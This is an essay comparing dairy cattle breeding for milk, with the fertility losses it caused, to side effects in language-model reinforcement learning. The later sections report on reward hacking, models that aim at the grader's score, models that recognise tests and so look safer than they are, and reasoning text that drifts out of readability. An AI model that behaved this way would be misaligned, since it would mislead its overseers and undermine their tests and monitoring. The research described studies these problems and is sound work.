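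Accounts differ on when fertility stopped declining. VanRaden and Seykora wrote that genetic merit for fertility had stopped falling in 1995, while conditions on farms kept lowering fertility. A geneticist at the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, in the trade publication Ag Proud, dates the turning point to 2000. UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era* puts the end of the decline in the mid-2000s. The recovery itself is clear in recorded US Holstein herds, where the average number of inseminations per conception fell from 2.5 in 2010 to 2.0 in 2020, according to the Ag Proud article.

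Breeding was only part of the reason fertility recovered. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that actual pregnancy rates have risen faster than genetic merit since 2000. It attributes some of the improvement to timed insemination, in which farmers use hormones to control when cows ovulate, so they don't have to spot when each one is in heat. But genes make a difference even under the same breeding programme. In one study the review describes, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant after 165 days on average, compared with 195 days in the bottom quarter.

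### What it costs to protect fertility

A simplified index with two traits shows why breeders could improve milk yield without losing fertility. Suppose they know each animal's genetic value for both traits exactly, and express both in standard deviations. They rank animals by milk + b × fertility, where b is the weight they choose. Selection on this sum changes fertility in proportion to b − 0.35, because the emphasis on milk pulls fertility down and the weight on fertility pushes it up. At b = 0.35 the two cancel out and fertility stays constant. Milk yield still improves, though a little more slowly than under selection for milk alone:

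share of the milk gain kept = √(1 − 0.35²) = 0.94

Breeders would give up 6% of the milk gain to avoid a delay of nearly 8 days per generation. This delay is larger than the earlier 4.3 days because perfect knowledge also makes selection for milk more effective. The share of the gain they lose depends heavily on the correlation. At −0.2, roughly the strength of the link between body weight and leg disorders in broilers, they would keep 98% of the gain, but at −0.9 they would keep only 44%.

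In practice, breeders have to estimate genetic values, and they estimate fertility much less accurately than milk. Reliability is the squared correlation between the estimated and the true value. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the share becomes:

share of the milk gain kept = (1 − r²) / √(1 + M × (r²/F − 2r²))

Here r is the genetic correlation, M the reliability for milk and F the reliability for fertility. If each cow has only one record of each trait, the reliabilities equal the heritabilities, 0.30 for milk and 0.04 for fertility, and breeders keep only 65% of the milk gain. One fertility record mostly reflects luck, so giving it enough weight to protect fertility means choosing many cows that happened to conceive quickly.

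Records from many daughters average out much of the luck. VanRaden and Seykora's example bull has reliabilities of 0.90 for milk and 0.55 for fertility, which raises the share to 89%. DNA testing helps with young animals that have no daughters yet. UW–Madison Extension reports that it makes fertility estimates 47 to 52% more reliable than estimates based on the parents alone. If nobody recorded fertility or anything related to it, breeders could stop the decline only by giving up selection for milk.

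### What has not recovered

The American index is designed to estimate profit, not to restore fertility to its 1964 level. Over a decade, USDA expects selection on the current version to add about 700 kg of milk and lower daughter pregnancy rate by 0.2 points, which adds less than a day to the time between calving and conception. It also expects conception rate, the share of inseminations that succeed, to rise by about 2 points and the feet and legs score to fall slightly. USDA acknowledges that animal welfare may be a goal of society but says it "is not assigned a monetary value" in the index. A health problem therefore counts only to the extent that it costs the farmer money.

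Daughter pregnancy rate has also become harder to interpret. With timed insemination, farmers can choose how long to wait before breeding each cow, so a long gap may reflect that choice rather than poor fertility. For this reason, USDA has moved some of the measure's value to conception rate. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* lists several things that can cause a real improvement: earlier ovulation after calving, a womb better able to sustain a pregnancy, and more obvious signs of heat, which help only if farmers rely on seeing them.

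Other breeds have done less well than Holsteins. A research summary from the South African dairy organisation Milk SA reports that fertility has been falling in most US dairy breeds, and in Jerseys since 1975. It also reports rising inbreeding in Holsteins, which reached 12.7% in bulls and 7.9% in cows in 2017 on a DNA-based measure.

Cows in Britain have become more fertile but leave the herd sooner. In *Milk recording data highlight improvements in fertility and somatic cell counts*, Taylor-Holt, Kossaibati and colleagues (2025) followed 195 herds of Holsteins and Friesians, a closely related breed. The figures below are for the median herd.

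| Measure | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inseminations that led to conception | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| Cows pregnant within 100 days of calving | 30.4% | 39.0% |
| Milk samples showing a persistently high cell count | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Milk per cow per year | 8,394 kg | 8,540 kg |
| Productive life | 1,483 days | 1,383 days |
| Cows leaving the herd each year | 22.7% | 27.6% |

These herds were larger than the British average and had all kept records for ten years, so they may be better managed than most. In 2021, productive life had fallen even lower, to 1,309 days.

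Shorter lives don't necessarily mean that cows are less healthy. Taylor-Holt and colleagues point to farmers who raise more young females than they need and replace older cows with them. An earlier analysis of the same data source found that farmers removed 6.6% of cows during their first lactation without ever trying to breed them again. Genetic progress encourages replacement because each generation should be more profitable than the last. The study did not record why each cow left, and some may have been sold to other herds, so it can't show how much of the change is due to poor health.

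## Does training an AI model on a narrow score work like breeding for one trait?

The same equation describes how a trait's average changes in a flock of chickens and in a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The geneticist George Price published it in 1970:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reproductive success + transmission term

The covariance is positive when animals with more of the trait leave more offspring than average. The transmission term covers any difference between parents and offspring. For example, a cow that conceived quickly by luck doesn't pass that luck on to her daughters, so this term cancels most of the apparent gain from selecting her for her record.

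Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the equation for reinforcement learning. The population is every answer the model might give, and an answer's reproductive success is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones open with a compliment. If a training step makes correct answers 10% more likely and wrong ones 10% less likely, the share of answers that open with a compliment rises from 50% to 51%, even though the reward doesn't depend on compliments.

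Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker trait" for a behaviour that training strengthens or weakens even though the reward does not target it. The counterpart in animals is a correlated response. Their animal example is the silver fox, which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding for tameness alone in 1959. Within a few generations, some of his foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

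The transmission term is zero for traits visible in an answer's text, such as whether it contains a compliment, because training doesn't change the text of a given answer. The term can matter for traits inside the network, which may come to represent the same concept differently as its weights change.

### An experiment with misleading hints

To test the equation, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts said that another person had suggested one of the four options, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. These hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run, and some models trained without hints. The researchers then tested every model on 512 separate questions, each with two different wrong hints, to see whether its answer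 changed with the hint.

Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. The equation's estimates of the total change came within 0.033 of the measured values, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

Because the Price equation is true by definition, that close match mainly confirms that the team estimated the equation's terms well. Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation also needs the model's probabilities from before and after each step, so it can account for changes but not forecast them.

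Random guessing is right 25% of the time, so a tiny model that is bad at arithmetic earns more reward during training by copying hints that are right half the time. Copying is therefore more like the aggression of the hens that laid more eggs by pecking their neighbours than like broilers' weak legs, which never helped a bird to grow.

The team's other two experiments more closely resemble what happened to the broiler's legs. In a simulation, they included a trait that was more common among good answers but had no effect on reward, and the trait spread. They also tracked 15 internal features in a larger Qwen model as it learned to solve word problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five training steps, but the model's accuracy kept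 improving after that.

### Can developers forecast side effects?

Dairy geneticists can predict roughly how many days of fertility a generation of selection for milk will cost. AI developers have started to make similar calculations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, borrows a formula from population genetics:

push on a behaviour per batch = learning constant × share of outputs showing it × its average advantage in reward

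Training reinforces a behaviour that appears in 1% of outputs only a fiftieth as strongly as one that appears in 50%, if both have the same advantage. Beam's developers found that a behaviour's initial frequency and advantage together predicted how it would change during training better than frequency alone did. They compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find and change the one responsible for a bad trait. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

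One side effect that developers already know about is that reinforcement learning can fill a reasoning model's written thinking with odd and apparently nonsensical language. The model writes this text before it answers, and people can read it to monitor the model. Koller (2026) found in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that the drift happens when a model learns to solve problems that its base model could not. Koller also proved that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward, and concluded that keeping the reasoning readable will reduce performance. The size of that trade-off matters too. In the simple dairy example, the equivalent loss was only 6% of the milk gain.

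### Competition for a limited budget

A covariance doesn't explain why two traits conflict. For milk and fertility, the usual explanation is that a cow has only so much energy after calving. In 2020, the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a general model of this kind of competition for a limited resource. Neth explains and criticises their model in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

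In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. The true goal depends on all of them and the proxy on only some. Improving any feature uses part of a fixed supply of resources. Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest value, because as long as one is above its minimum, the optimizer can lower it and use the freed resources to improve a feature the proxy includes.

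Neth's example has two features, which could be milk (x) and fertility (y). Their true value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the budget limits 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing milk alone gives 4.25 of milk and no fertility, so a farmer who started with 3 of each and did this would reduce the total from 6 to 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a general condition, called Compactness, under which this must end badly. It roughly requires that, with fixed resources, increasing one feature without limit at the expense of another eventually lowers the true value. If this condition holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, maximizing the proxy can make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

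Neth objects that the feature may not be able to fall that far. A farmer who started with 2 of each would end up slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4, because fertility cannot fall below zero. Compactness also rules out any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail for such goals too.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. Dairy farming easily meets this condition, since a herd that never conceived would soon stop giving milk. For the same reason, though, breeding for milk could never have driven fertility to zero. Neth's result describes only the end point of optimization, and breeders added fertility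 to their index long before reaching it.

It is less clear what limited resource a model's abilities would compete for. Learning to code doesn't have to use up anything the model needs to be polite, and developers can build a larger network, whereas a cow can eat only so much. The comparison works better for a model acting as an agent. If its score rewards finishing tasks quickly, any time it spends checking its work lowers that score.

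### When does more optimization do harm?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the answer depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. They model the proxy as the true goal plus an error, as in regressional Goodhart, and ask what happens as people select higher and higher scores.

If the goal and the error in measuring it both follow bell curves, huge errors are extremely rare, so selecting harder keeps helping. But if huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and beyond some point higher scores go with worse results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such cases is that selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive even if the goal and the measure have a correlation of 0.9. Safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

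Reward hacking can cause large scoring errors. A program that cheats on its tests can get full marks however bad it is, so the highest-scoring programs may be the ones that cheat best. Milk records are less prone to such errors because luck can raise a cow's yield only by a limited amount.

If the errors are independent of quality, selection does no worse than picking at random, so such errors can't explain why selected Holsteins became less fertile than unselected ones. A trait falls below its starting point only if the measure favours animals that are worse in that trait, as happens when the two have a negative genetic correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can be unlimited if the largest errors occur among the options that serve the goal worst.

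### Models can aim at the score

Unlike a hen, a model can aim at the score its developers use. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. An AI that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly, which can look like good behaviour. For example, it might solve a coding task honestly only because it expects a grader to catch it cheating.

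Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks saying that its grader rewards one style of code and its users prefer another. A second copy got the same documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write in the style their grader supposedly prefers, the grader's preferences influence them more than the users' do. The team repeated the test with the developer's leadership and a fictional EU regulation in place of the users.

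They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' preferences between them stayed small and changed less. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader, including in a test where it could finish a task only by breaking a promise.

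As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120b, an open model, before and after others trained it to reward-hack. The gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, but its makers thought it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the o3 result, since the models and their training differ, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The variety of training tasks may explain the difference. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the reward helps on every task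 while a narrower habit helps on only a few.

### Flaws that tests miss

Vets can see that a broiler is lame, and farmers' records show when each cow conceived. Other flaws are harder to see, such as the lethal deletion in Nordic Red cattle or a leaking heart valve in a broiler. But the animals did not behave differently because someone was examining them.

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compared two versions of the model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. Earlier work found that such awareness makes models look safer than they are. Ordinary training on example answers also increased this awareness substantially,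 so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

Developers have some advantages over vets. They can run the same model through thousands of tests, look inside it and go back to an earlier version. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training instead of checking only the finished model.

### How precisely can training aim?

Breeding also follows a kind of gradient. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, analyses the standard equation for selection on several traits at once:

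change in average traits = genetic covariance matrix × direction of steepest improvement

The matrix records how much each trait varies genetically and which traits vary together. These patterns turn the population away from the steepest path, which is how selection for milk also changes fertility. Large steps can also overshoot the best value, and if they are large enough, each generation lands farther from it than the last. Gradient descent has the same problem.

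Basic gradient descent has no such matrix, because it calculates a separate adjustment for every weight. But the deflection reappears in the model's behaviour, because different behaviours depend on the same weights. A change that improves coding can also alter how the model talks to people.

Developers still have much finer control than breeders. They can reward one answer to one question and test the result the same day, while a cattle breeder must choose among existing animals and wait years for their daughters' records. This favours Christiano's hopeful view of the breeding comparison. It does less to address Sabien's worry about traits that the selector can't detect. A precise optimizer can also exploit a mistake in the score more thoroughly than a breeder could.

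### Whose goal failed?

Broiler companies wanted cheap meat and largely got it, so growth did not fail as a proxy for what they wanted. The birds' suffering was mostly harm to a third party. Holsteins are a better example of proxy failure. Farmers bred them for milk because it made money, but the resulting infertility cost those same farmers money.

The two problems call for different remedies. Dairy farmers had good reason to adopt a better index once one existed, but broiler companies often have no such reason, so pressure has to come from buyers or governments.

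AI has both problems. A coding model that cheats on its tests fails the company that trained it. Recommendation systems that maximize clicks are harder to classify. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use them as an example of Goodhart's law, since critics blame them for spreading misinformation and anger. But if a platform wants advertising revenue and gets it, its users are in much the same position as the broilers.

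The animals illustrate some of Manheim and Garrabrant's four Goodhart variants better than others:

- **Regressional:** Record milk yields fit, because they are partly luck.
- **Extremal:** Broilers are the best example, because their hearts did not keep pace with their growth. Holstein fertility fits less well, because it fell at an almost constant rate from the start.
- **Causal:** Timed insemination comes close, because it makes pregnancy records a worse guide to a cow's genes.
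- **Adversarial:** Neither animal illustrates this variant, but a reward-seeking model could.

### A broader target for models

Dairy breeders slowed and partly reversed the damage by adding fertility and health to their index. Soubki and colleagues suggest a similar fix for AI models: subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. Developers would have to know about the trait and measure it well, and the measure would itself become a target.

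OpenAI has tried rewarding good traits instead. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They used a language model to write realistic conversations that would put these traits under pressure, in twelve fields including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain.

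The researchers devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to these conversations and the rest to the usual tasks. They compared this model with one trained only on the usual tasks, using the same amount of computing.

| Measure | Result of adding the beneficial traits |
|---|---|
| Score on the traits themselves | 0.607, compared with 0.406 |
| Other alignment tests with a better score | 44 of 53 |
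| Average change on those 53 tests | +9.1 percentage points |
| Statistically significant improvements | 30 |
| Statistically significant declines | 3 |

In another run, the beneficial conversations were only about health, but the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including some for deception and for reward hacking in code. This looks like a helpful correlated response. The main model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts.

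It also held up better after further training on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the protection came from the beneficial traits. They present the fifteen traits as a starting point for research and leave open which values AI should have. Højmark and colleagues' work raises a further difficulty, because a reward-seeking model might also score well on alignment tests.

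In an independent replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) wrote their own training data because OpenAI's is not public. They reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, but saw much weaker effects on other models. They suspect their data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.
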